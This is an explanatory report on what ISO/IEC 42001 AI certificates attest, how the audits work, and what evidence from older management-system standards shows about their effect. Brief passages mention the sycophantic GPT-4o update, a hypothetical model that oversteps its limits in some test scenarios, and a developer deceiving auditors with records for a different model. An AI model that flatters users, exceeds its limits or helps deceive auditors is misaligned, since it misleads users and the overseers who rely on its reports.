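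This makes the statement of applicability one of the most useful documents a buyer can request, because two suppliers with the same certificate may have excluded different controls, for good or weak reasons. The certifier must check the statement against the supplier's work. ISOQAR, a certifier, explains in its *ISO 42001 2023 Customer Guidance* (2025) that the risk assessment must extend to the boundaries of the activities in the certified scope, and that the statement must reflect this.

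### Two certified companies, two levels of risk

The organisation sets the criteria for accepting risk. According to the paraphrase of control A.2.2 in ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025), the AI policy should align with the organisation's strategy, values, risk tolerance and legal requirements, and take account of possible effects on other people. In a published comparison of its AI risk framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, NIST, the US standards institute, matched the framework's passage on deciding how much risk management to do, "based on the organization's risk tolerance", to the standard's clauses on AI risk assessment and treatment.

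Suppose one supplier decides that its software may miss up to 4 tumours in every 100, and a second supplier decides to accept up to 12. Both write down their reasons, measure their miss rates and promise to act if they exceed their limits. The first supplier then measures 5 in every 100 and does nothing. The second measures 11, which is within its limit. An auditor should record a failure at the first supplier and may find nothing wrong at the second, although the second supplier's software misses more than twice as many tumours.

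The same standard has to work for a company that recommends shoes and one that looks for cancer, and no single error rate would suit both. Dhiman writes that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the substantive definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. A company still can't choose its criteria entirely at will. The auditor could object if the competitor had ignored a legal limit or never considered how missed tumours affect patients. But if the competitor had considered the patients and still settled on 12, the auditor could not cite a number in the standard against it.

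### From the first audit to renewal

Before an auditor arrives, the organisation needs a working system and some records of its use. Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a readiness guide from an audit firm, allows about four months to define the scope, assess impacts, introduce and monitor controls, and carry out an internal audit. In the first stage of certification, in month five, the auditor reviews the documents and design and checks that key items such as the statement of applicability, the impact assessment and the internal audit exist. In the second stage, in months six to eight, the auditor tests whether the controls operate as described.

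At the supplier, the second-stage auditor might choose the data-quality control from the statement of applicability and check how it was applied to one recent release. The auditor would ask for the data checks that the company's procedure requires, interview the engineer who made them and see whether anyone dealt with the faults. An auditor for a process scheme such as LNE's might examine whether the same checks were technically sound, including whether any patient's scans ended up in both training and test data. The AIMS auditor could reasonably go that far too, but has the rest of the organisation to cover and may move on once the records show that people followed the procedure.

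Auditors grade failures as major or minor. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a major non-conformity is one that affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and the certifier must verify that the client has corrected it before granting a certificate. For a minor one, the certifier can accept a plan to correct it. People at the certifier who did not carry out the audit then review the report and decide whether to grant the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year and a renewal audit before it expires. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, received its certificate in November 2024 and reported that its first surveillance audit, a year later, ended with no findings, which means the auditors found no failures in what they examined.

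The time needed for certification varies widely. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, report that IBM completed the process in under three months with "zero non-conformities". Le Hors and Leist, in *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, report "zero major non-conformities", which leaves room for minor ones. A large company with years of practice in other management systems could plausibly move that fast. The claims of E Com Security Solutions, a consultancy, are harder to believe. The company advertises on Amazon's marketplace that every client it has guided passed at the first attempt, and that the whole job, from first assessment to support during both audit stages, typically takes two weeks. A system that new would have almost no history of monitoring or correction for an auditor to sample, so a buyer should ask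 how long the AIMS had been running when it was audited.

### Rules for the auditors

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules specific to AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Several well-known AI companies already held certificates by then, so their first audits predate the new standard. The details below come from the final draft of January 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

Under the draft, a certifier must define what its staff need to know about AI, the relevant law, management-system standards and the client's business. The audit team also needs knowledge of the technical area, which can combine a type of AI with a field of application, such as image recognition in healthcare for the scan-reading software. This knowledge can be spread across the team. The certifier also decides how deep the knowledge has to go, so the accreditation body's view of whether that level is high enough matters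 a great deal.

The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It may teach public courses using generic material, and it may point out opportunities for improvement during an audit as long as it does not recommend a particular solution.

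Preliminary assessments are close to the limit of what a certifier may do for a client before an audit. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a service page from the large certifier DNV, suggests that clients consider a preliminary evaluation by their certification body so that they can correct weaknesses before the official process. The draft allows work before the audit if its sole purpose is to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready. It prohibits work that takes the form of an audit or leads to company-specific advice. A list of gaps is probably acceptable, but if the evaluator also explains how to close them, the certifier would be auditing its own suggestions.

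ISO/IEC 42006 also limits how far certifiers can compete by offering shorter audits. Its annex on audit time is mandatory, and a second annex gives worked examples. In the draft, audit time is calculated from the number of people under the organisation's control who take part in AI life cycle processes, and then adjusted for other factors. If 60 of the supplier's 900 staff develop, test or maintain AI, the calculation uses 60. The draft has separate provisions for surveillance audits, renewals, organisations with several sites and extensions of scope.

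Headcount is a reasonable guide to how many records and procedures auditors must check, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. Six engineers could build software that reads every mammogram in a small country, and their audit would be shorter than one for 200 people working on shoe recommendations unless the adjustment factors compensated.

### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit applied to Cruise

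On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre finished. Investigators later also found failings in how Cruise communicated and reported the incident.

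*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) uses the incident to try out a method for getting more information from an AIMS audit. The method breaks Clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions. For each question, an assessor records whether the organisation conforms, which part of the organisation or machine the evidence concerns, how mature the practice is, and how mature it should be given the risk. A set of rules then determines the recommended next steps.

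The public record on Cruise contained enough evidence to answer 51 of the questions, and the answers were 50 non-conformities and one conformity. The problems concerned the company's governance, the car's perception of the pedestrian, its decision to move again and remote staff's ability to stop it. The extra information is useful because two major non-conformities can call for different work. For example, one finding, under the clause on communication, concerned what Cruise disclosed and calls for work on disclosure and escalation. Another, under the clause on operation, concerned the car's behaviour after the collision and calls for engineers to examine the control logic.

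The exercise does not show that certification would have prevented the injury. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 two months after the crash, so Cruise could not have held a certificate at the time. Surve and colleagues knew what had gone wrong before they started, and acknowledge that public incident reports emphasise failures and seldom describe routine work that went well. The other 108 questions remained unanswered. An auditor visiting that September would have started from Cruise's own risk assessment. If nobody at Cruise had considered that a person might be trapped under a stationary car, the manoeuvre would have looked like a sensible way to clear the road.

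Surve and colleagues also invented a mobile robot maker and operator, Meridian Robotics, and wrote a full set of documents for it. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 89.9%. Only 49 of those 143 answers, or 34.3%, came with strong evidence that the company monitored and improved the practice and coordinated it across the parts of the system. Other reasonable thresholds for strong evidence gave figures between 22.4% and 46.2%. These percentages come from the inventors' own assessment of an imaginary company, so they don't show how certified firms perform. Meridian would not have received a certificate as it stood, because it had seven major non-conformities.

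The assessment is more informative about what an AIMS audit focuses on. At Meridian, 127 of the 159 questions concerned governance, and the other 32 concerned a particular part of the robots or the people supervising them. Meridian had also excluded its fleet's communication network, which carried the commands to stop, from the scope of the AIMS. An auditor who accepted that boundary would have had no reason to examine the network. Surve and colleagues state that conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 does not validate a system's safety or security, and they present their method as a way to decide where to follow up with technical testing.

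### What the certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that a certifier audited a sample of the organisation's AI management system and concluded that, within the stated scope, it met the standard. ISO/IEC 42006 includes an optional template for the certificate's wording. For example, the two-page *Certificate of Registration* (2025), which the certifier A-LIGN issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, gives buyers the scope, the location, the departments involved, the version of the statement of applicability and an expiry date three years after the certification decision.

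The certificate's scope covers all of Automation Anywhere's AI-based automation products, including those that run on other companies' language models. It lists the company's roles as AI provider and AI user, so it covers how Automation Anywhere manages its use of those models, not how their developers trained them. According to ISOQAR, the audit has to identify the client's role, so a buyer can reasonably expect a clear answer about what that role is.

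A-LIGN states in the small print that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified, whether inside or outside the scope. It also forbids the company to put the certification mark on products. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2026), for the ISO 9001 quality system behind Google Cloud, disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization" because the assessments rely on samples.

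The best-known official explanation of such certificates is IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*. It tells customers to expect that a certified organisation "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements". They can also expect the organisation to understand what its customers need, control the characteristics of its products, correct faults and look for their causes. The document adds that certification does not mean that the organisation will always achieve 100% conformity, that its product is superior, or that the product itself is certified. IAF's *Expected Outcomes of Management Systems Certification* (2019) announced a replacement that covers management systems more generally.

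The negative half of that statement also applies to AI, but a hospital should be careful about applying the positive half. Under ISO 9001, much of what the organisation has to meet comes from the customer's requirements, which the hospital can write into a contract. ISO/IEC 42001 relies more on the organisation's own objectives and risk criteria, so the certificate gives the hospital weaker grounds for expectations about what it will receive.

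Certifiers make a reasonable case that the certificate is still worth having. *ISO/IEC 42001*, from the British standards body and certifier BSI, lists benefits that include clear responsibility for AI decisions, consistent handling of risks, regular review and credentials that a company can present in tenders. BSI says more than 100 organisations are working with it towards certification. DNV adds that outside auditors can spot gaps that insiders miss. Both companies sell the service, but the argument does not depend on their word. A supplier that has to list its AI systems, name someone responsible for each and answer to an outside auditor every year will probably find some problems it would otherwise have missed. DNV also says certification shows that governance is in place "to ensure" that AI is responsible and trustworthy, which is more than an auditor can establish from a sample.

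The certificate can also save work in a stricter assessment. Draft ISO/IEC 42006 says in its introduction that AIMS certification can form part of a scheme for products, processes or services under ISO/IEC 17065, where the existing certificate helps to avoid repeating tests. A scheme for scan-reading software could accept the supplier's certificate as evidence of how it controls documents and handles complaints, which would give assessors more time to run the software on scans with known answers. Any mark on the product would come from the wider scheme rather than the supplier's certificate.

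### How companies advertise it

Companies tend to describe their certificates accurately in technical texts and less accurately in promotional ones. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, on its Granite language models, states that the Granite AI management system has the certificate. The announcement by Gauthier and Leist says the same, but also quotes David Cox, IBM's vice-president for AI models, as "honored to earn ISO 42001 certification for our flagship Granite models".

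The difference was lost in trade-press coverage. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* reports that the models "are ISO 42001 certified". It attributes the certification to ISO, which does not certify anybody, and describes the certifier, Schellman, as having "assisted" IBM. Schellman's job was to audit IBM's management system, and a certifier that had helped to build the system should have refused to audit it. A reader of the article would conclude that an international body had approved the models.

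Other advertisements make similar mistakes. Salesforce, a business-software company, announced that it had achieved "accreditation", although only its certifier could be accredited. Anaplan, which sells planning software, tells customers that an independently audited system "actually proves" a vendor's commitments to transparency and accountability. ServiceNow, another business-software company, calls its certificate a milestone towards safer AI, but correctly explains in a footnote that it covers only the company's AI management system, which is more useful for a buyer to know.

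AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* are more restrained, stating that an independent party has validated that AWS is "taking proactive steps" to manage the risks and opportunities of AI, which is close to what an auditor can find out. Anthropic (2025) likewise described its certificate as independent validation that it had a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. It listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's elements. The auditors' task was to examine Anthropic's arrangements for this verification, though a hurried reader could think the certifier had verified the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude models.

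### Certificates at frontier developers

Certification is common but not universal among the companies that build or host the most capable models. The table draws on the companies' own pages, including announcements by Manfra (2024), Google Cloud's head of risk and compliance, and by Microsoft (2025).

| Company | What the company lists as covered | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe | November 2024 |
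| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | December 2024 |
| Anthropic | Its AI management system | January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat; separately, Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot | March 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| OpenAI | No ISO/IEC 42001 certificate listed in July 2026 | |

All of these scopes except Anthropic's cover platforms and applications. Amazon's Bedrock, for instance, gives customers access to models from several developers. A certificate for Bedrock covers how Amazon manages the service, so a customer who wants to know how a particular model came to behave as it does has to ask the model's developer. Microsoft makes such enquiries easier by offering customers the audit report for Microsoft 365 Copilot as well as the certificate.

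OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists security and privacy audits, including ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* adds two standards for cloud services. Neither lists ISO/IEC 42001, so customers need other evidence of how OpenAI governs its work. The absence of this certificate does not show that OpenAI manages AI badly.

A certificate can stay in place while the developer's models change. Schellman had issued Anthropic's certificate by January 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry register, still included it in December 2025, and Anthropic still listed it among the credentials for its commercial products in July 2026. Suppose a certified developer releases two models over a similar period and tests how often each one oversteps the limits it has been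 given. The first does so in 40% of test scenarios and its successor in 4%.

Measured behaviour would then have changed by a factor of ten while the certificate stayed the same. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on such behaviour, so the auditors would not necessarily have missed anything. The improvement might even be a sign that the management system was working, if the developer had measured a problem in one model and reduced it in the next. But a customer deciding whether to give one of these models access to its files would want to know about the difference, and could learn of it only from the tests.

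## How management-system certification has performed in other industries

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sets no limit on a model's behaviour, but it could still be useful to a buyer if certified companies tend to do less harm than uncertified ones. It is too early to check this for AI, because a study of outcomes needs several years of records from before and after certification, and the standard and the rules for its auditors are too new to provide them. No published study appears to compare the harm done by AI systems from certified and uncertified organisations.

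The nearest research concerns how organisations work. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring the risks of AI systems, cites work by Biroğul on how adopting ISO/IEC 42001 can improve an organisation's practices in ethical AI governance. Better practices may lead to fewer missed tumours, but confirming this would require counting the missed tumours. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) reviews ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework, among others, and finds that none requires evidence that an AI system benefits the communities it serves. Certification therefore won't automatically produce the figures that researchers need.

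The best available evidence comes from OHSAS 18001 for workplace safety (since replaced by ISO 45001), ISO 14001 for the environment and ISO 9001 for quality. These older management-system standards work in much the same way as ISO/IEC 42001, and none sets a limit on injuries, emissions or defects. Governments have collected figures on injuries and pollution for decades, so researchers can compare certified and uncertified sites.

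### Selection and treatment

Suppose certified factories have three injuries a year for every 100 workers and uncertified factories have five. Certification may have made the factories safer (a treatment effect), or safer factories may have been more likely to apply (a selection effect). Either effect helps a buyer who only wants to find a careful supplier. A government considering compulsory certification needs a treatment effect, because a certificate that every factory must hold no longer distinguishes the careful ones.

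To separate the two, researchers often match certified factories with uncertified ones that looked similar beforehand and compare how each group changed. If both groups start with 50 injuries a year, and the uncertified group falls to 45 while the certified group falls to 36, the estimated effect of certification is a 20% reduction, from 45 to 36. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any advantage the certified factories already had and any improvement that happened everywhere.

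Comparing changes in injuries at certified and uncertified factories can give certification too much credit. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and replace the dangerous machines in the same year. Injuries would have fallen without the certificate, but because the uncertified factories had no such manager, the whole fall would look like an effect of certification.

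### Injuries at certified workplaces

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from some of the world's largest certifiers, covering 1995 to 2016, with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought OHSAS 18001 certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, they estimated that certification reduced total cases by 20%, and cases in which the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%.

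This is probably the most encouraging evidence that management-system certificates indicate something about safety. BSI, which sells such certification, puts the sample at roughly 300 certified establishments. It overstates the findings when it says that the research could "conclusively prove" that a standard of this kind benefits the organisation as a whole. The study measured injuries and illnesses, and matching cannot rule out that a new manager, rather than certification, was responsible for the improvement. The figures also depend on what employers record. A new safety system might lead a workplace to record injuries it used to ignore, which would hide some of the benefit, or make workers reluctant to report them, which would exaggerate it.

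Canada has a separate scheme, the Certificate of Recognition, for employers' safety management systems. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to…*, matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 uncertified ones from 2009 to 2020. Injuries that kept people off work fell 28% more at the certified firms (95% confidence interval 16% to 37%), and serious injuries fell 20% more. Injuries that did not keep people off work fell no further than at the uncertified firms.

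The number of minor injuries at certified firms did not rise relative to other firms, which it should have done if certified firms had only relabelled serious injuries as minor ones. But the benefit appeared only in construction, and small firms showed no effect. Macpherson and McLeod also warn that the result for construction may reflect selection they could not measure.

Earlier research on the same certificate in British Columbia and Alberta found a smaller advantage, with lost-time injury rates falling 12 to 14% more at certified firms, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). Results were worse in Iran, where only one of three certified companies became safer after certification. A comparison with three uncertified companies there found no benefit, although six companies are too few to support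 a firm conclusion.

Evidence on ISO 9001 is less direct, because the standard concerns quality but researchers have mostly studied how it affects the companies that adopt it. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California and found that adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. This is of some relevance to the hospital, since a bankrupt supplier cannot fix its software. But companies that expect to last may be more willing to pay for certification, and a company's survival is weak evidence of how well its product works.

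*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* examines whether ISO 9001 certification also improves safety, on the theory that sloppy work causes both defects and accidents. Across 92 countries between 1993 and 2012, a 1% increase in a country's number of certificates was associated with a 0.04% fall in its rate of occupational injuries. On that estimate, a 50% increase in certificates would correspond to a fall of about 2% in the injury rate. National totals cannot show whether the certified firms were the ones that became safer.

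### Pollution and compliance with the law

In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. ISO 14001-certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the analysis controlled for past emissions, past compliance and the decision to seek certification.

In a companion study, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 facilities, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking air-pollution rules. Their model first estimates how likely a facility was to become certified, given its size, inspections, emissions and record. It then estimates the effect of certification on compliance, correcting for unmeasured factors that could influence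 both.

Potoski and Prakash's model implies that certification reduced a facility's non-compliance by about 25 days a year. The averages they report differ by only about four days a year, with certified facilities out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the model's adjustments, which imply that certified facilities would have done worse than the others without certification.

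Selection here seems to have worked in the opposite direction from OHSAS 18001, where the safer workplaces applied. That is plausible, since facilities with middling records were the most likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation. But an estimate that depends so heavily on adjustments deserves less confidence than one visible in the unadjusted averages. This selection pattern also means a buyer cannot assume that certificate holders were the better firms to begin with.

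It isn't clear how much certification adds to a management system. *The Promise of Different Types of Environmental Management Systems for Voluntary Governance* (Kim and Darnall, 2009) used a survey of 4,187 managers of manufacturing facilities in seven countries. Facilities with an environmental management system reported reductions in waste, pollution and natural resource use, whether or not the system was certified, and there was no strong evidence that certified systems did better. The managers described their own facilities, and only about a quarter of those who received the survey answered it, so the two groups may have looked more alike than they were.

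The regulators and plant managers whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed thought the outside audit mattered more, and repeatedly said that it discouraged firms from neglecting their commitments. Both views could be right if careful firms would run a good system anyway and less careful ones need someone to check on them.

Average effects can also hide large differences between sites. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, studied US makers of transport equipment and found that certification reduced on-site toxic releases among the heaviest-polluting 10% of facilities. It did not reduce off-site releases, which come from waste sent elsewhere.

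### Keeping the paperwork and changing nothing

A firm can get most of the commercial benefit of a certificate as soon as it is certified, but following the standard takes years of continued work. Some firms therefore keep the documents an auditor wants to see without changing how they work, a practice researchers call decoupling. A factory might have an excellent written procedure for inspecting its solvent tanks but fill in three months of inspection records the week before the audit.

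Decoupling helps explain why studies of the same standard disagree. Research published in 2011 measured how thoroughly individual facilities with ISO 14001 certificates had put the standard into practice. Facilities that had implemented it thoroughly had better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Those that had implemented it poorly did not differ significantly from uncertified facilities, and neither did the certified facilities as a whole. A study with many thorough firms in its sample could therefore find a benefit that a study with more careless firms would miss.

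For a buyer, this makes the certificate less useful than information about how the firm uses its system. The Institute for Work & Health reports that, in the Canadian safety scheme, injury rates differed between certified companies with high audit scores and those with low ones, which suggests that audit results can provide some of this information. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate carries no score, but the hospital could ask the supplier for its audit report, or for dated examples of releases it delayed because of a risk assessment. If the management system has never changed a decision, the supplier probably isn't really using it.

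### The PIP breast implants

Deliberate fraud is an extreme form of decoupling. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. EU law required an independent assessment before PIP could sell them, and the company chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which examined the design documents and audited the quality system. The documents specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone not approved for use in the body.

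TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory repeatedly over about ten years, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence of the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that an unusual number of implants had ruptured. By then around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

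Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Schmitt argued that if TÜV Rheinland had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that the company was not using the approved gel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what medical device law required of the certifier.

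In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU court ruled that a certifier in this position had no general duty to make unannounced visits or to examine the devices or the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left it to national law to decide when a certifier must compensate patients. The German court then rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence.

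Under the ruling, a certifier had to investigate further once it had grounds for suspicion, but an audit of documents that the manufacturer had prepared was unlikely to provide any. Testing the gel in a few finished implants, or comparing the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold, could have exposed the fraud. The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices, and certifiers must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the manufacturer's products.

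An AI developer could deceive an auditor in much the same way, by showing the records for a carefully tested model while its customers use a different one. The deception would take less effort because the developer would have no barrels to move. Auditors can guard against it by choosing a version running at a customer's site and asking for that version's records.

### The fire at Ali Enterprises

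In August 2012 Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, received a certificate for SA8000, a standard on working conditions owned by the American organisation Social Accountability International. SA8000 covers health and safety as well as management, so its auditors are supposed to inspect the workplace and not only the procedures. The Italian certifier RINA issued the certificate based on a local contractor's audit.

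On 11 September the factory burned down, killing more than 250 people. Many could not get out because the windows had bars and exits were locked. A Pakistani court convicted two men of arson in 2020. Auditors could not have predicted the arson, but their job included checking escape routes, which matter however a fire starts.

PIP hid the evidence from its auditors, whereas the barred windows at Ali Enterprises were in plain view. The Ali Enterprises audit itself failed. SA8000 already covered the hazard, so better requirements would not have helped much, and the certificate was only weeks old, so the factory had hardly had time to deteriorate. A customer in Europe who saw the certificate had no way to tell whether the audit had been careful.

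### Which findings apply to AI

The modest benefits in the safety studies could plausibly carry over to AI problems that are frequent and easy to notice. A supplier of scan-reading software has many such problems, including mislabelled images, slow answers to fault reports and releases that skip a test. A management system that requires staff to count them every month and fix the causes might well reduce them, as such systems seem to have reduced injuries on Canadian building sites. But a reduction of 20 or 30% would still leave most of these problems in place.

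Decoupling should carry over to AI almost unchanged because it comes from the incentives around certificates, not from anything particular to factories. AI companies also want certificates for tenders, and their auditors also work from samples of documents. Decoupling may even be easier in AI development, since a team can use a language model to produce convincing paperwork with little effort.

The estimates of how much certification reduces harm are much harder to transfer to AI. When a worker breaks an arm, the employer usually knows the same day, and the cause is often obvious. If scan-reading software misses a tumour, the patient may find out a year later at another hospital. The doctors there may blame a fast-growing cancer or the radiologist who also read the scan, and the supplier may never hear about it. Management systems work by correcting failures that somebody has noticed, so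 they help less when failures stay hidden.

Rare harms are also hard to study, even when everybody notices them. Suppose an uncertified developer averages one serious AI incident every 100 years, and certification reduces that rate by 20%. Researchers who followed 300 certified and 300 uncertified developers would expect 2.4 incidents a year in the first group and three in the second. They would need more than a century of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The same study of factories, with about five injuries a year at each, would need only a few months.

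The effect of certification is even harder to measure among frontier AI developers. There are only a handful of them, most of the best known already hold certificates, and no uncertified company is similar enough to Google to serve as a comparison. Even a large difference between certified and uncertified developers would therefore be weak evidence of certification's effect.

The effect of certification may also depend on the surrounding law. Potoski and Prakash studied factories that government inspectors were already visiting, and they do not claim that ISO 14001 would work as well if regulation were weaker. In contrast, *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* found that the association between ISO 9001 and fewer injuries was stronger in countries with weak legal protection for workers. Neither result is a firm guide to AI, where many systems have no regular inspector and the people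 they harm often have no connection with the company that made them.

Researchers could still learn something useful by starting with common errors. They could compare miss rates, before and after certification, at hospitals whose supplier gained a certificate and at similar hospitals whose supplier did not. Hospitals would need to record errors in the same way, and certifiers would need to share the dates and scopes of their certificates, as several did for Viswanathan and colleagues.

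## Standards for AI services

A study that counts missed tumours before and after a supplier gains a certificate is hard to interpret if the software changes several times during that period. Such changes are common when the hospital sends its scans over the internet to be analysed on the supplier's computers instead of installing the software itself. The hospital is then buying a service, which the supplier can change without the hospital doing anything or noticing.

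### How a service differs from a product

A product exists before the customer receives it. If the hospital installs version 3.1 on its own machines, a laboratory can test another copy of version 3.1, and the results will apply to the hospital's copy until somebody replaces it. A service exists only while the provider delivers it, so the results of a test on Monday apply to Tuesday's scan readings only if the provider runs the service the same way on both days.

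The provider of an AI service can replace or retrain the model, rewrite the instructions that go with each request, or tighten the filter that checks answers before customers see them, all without changing the service's web address. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. A tester who examined ChatGPT at the start of April or in the middle of May would have missed the problem.

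A service can also get worse while its model stays the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in how Anthropic ran its servers lowered the quality of some answers from its Claude models. One fault sent short requests to servers set up for much longer ones and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to one model. The quality of a service therefore depends on the provider's operations as well as the service's design, and customers don't control the servers as a hospital running installed software does.

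Some providers let customers choose a dated version of a model and keep using it for a while. This makes testing more worthwhile, because the hospital uses the same version it tested. But the provider can still change the filters and servers around the model, and it usually retires the old version eventually.

### Requirements for the service and for running it

A service standard sets requirements for what the customer receives. For a scan-reading service, it could require the provider to return 99% of readings within ten minutes, report an outage within an hour and give 30 days' notice before changing the model. A hospital using the service could check all of this from its own records, without visiting the provider. CEN Guide 15, from the European standards body, helps committees choose the topics for such standards. According to the summary at standards.ie, the guide also explains how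 service standards relate to management systems.

The best-known standard with "service" in its title, ISO/IEC 20000-1, is a management-system standard. It sets requirements for the system an organisation uses to plan, deliver and improve its services. The standard leaves the service targets to the provider, which has to agree them with its customers and measure its performance against them. The provider also has to control changes and deal with faults and their causes.

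Two suppliers can both hold an ISO/IEC 20000-1 certificate while promising different levels of availability, if they keep their promises and respond properly when they fail to. In a 30-day month, a supplier that promises 99.9% availability may be down for 43 minutes, while one that promises 99% may be down for more than seven hours. These promises also do not cover accuracy. A service is fully available if it responds within two seconds at any hour of the day, even if it misses one tumour in five.

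The certificate is still somewhat useful to a buyer of AI because it gives reason to expect that the supplier assesses and approves changes before making them. This matters a great deal when a change of model can alter every reading. But the hospital has to write the numbers it cares about, including a limit on missed tumours, into the contract.

### SOC 2 reports

Providers of online services usually answer customers' questions about security with a SOC 2 report, an attestation report written by an independent accounting firm. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the provider decides which of the other four to add.

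Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. It comes closest to covering whether scan readings are right, so a hospital should check whether the supplier included it. Even then, the auditor measures the system against the supplier's own commitments.

One of the supplier's controls might be a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to the live service. The supplier describes its system and controls in writing, and the auditor examines them for either a Type 1 or a Type 2 report. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion as of a single date. The hospital can learn from it that the approval rule existed and was suitable for its purpose on 30 June. A Type 2 report covers a period, usually three to twelve months, and also includes the auditor's opinion on whether the controls worked during that time.

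The difference is large for a service because a supplier could introduce the approval rule on 29 June, obtain a clean Type 1 report and drop the rule in July. To obtain a clean Type 2 report for the whole year, it would have to show that engineers also followed the rule in March and October. New companies often start with Type 1, reasonably, because they don't yet have a year of records, but a supplier that still offers only a Type 1 report three years later should have a good explanation.

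Neither type covers the time after the report's end date. If a Type 2 report covers the period to 31 December and the hospital reads it in May, the auditor has given no opinion on the four months or more since then. Suppliers often write a "bridge letter" to fill this gap, saying that nothing important has changed, but no auditor checks it.

### Samples and exceptions

Auditors can't examine everything that happened in a year, so they check a sample. If a supplier made 400 changes to the live service, the auditor might get the full list, pick perhaps 25 and ask for each one's approval record. If the supplier's software blocks unapproved changes, the auditor may instead inspect the setting and test it once, since the software applies the same rule every time unless someone alters it.

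A sample of 25 changes reveals widespread neglect but can miss occasional lapses. If engineers skipped the approval for 20 of the 400 changes, there is a 27% chance that the sample includes none of those 20, one of which could have introduced a faulty model.

When the auditor finds that a control did not work as described, the report lists an exception, such as 1 of 25 sampled changes having no approval. The provider can add an explanation, which the auditor does not vouch for. If the auditor judges the exceptions serious enough to mean that the provider failed to meet one of the criteria, the auditor qualifies the opinion by stating in it where the provider fell short. The opinion can remain clean if other controls made up for the lapse. The hospital should therefore read the pages on tests and results, because the opinion at the front may not mention an exception that matters to it.

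An auditor reports an exception when a control was not followed, whether or not patients were affected. If engineers tested and approved a new model according to the supplier's procedure, and the model then missed twice as many tumours as the old one, the auditor would have no exception to report. But it would count as an exception if an engineer forgot to record the approval of a harmless change to a button's colour.

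The hospital also needs to check which companies the report covers. Many AI services run on another company's model or on rented servers. A provider can leave these suppliers' controls out of its SOC 2 report if it discloses the omission there. The hospital would then need a second report, from the model's developer or the server owner, to cover those controls.

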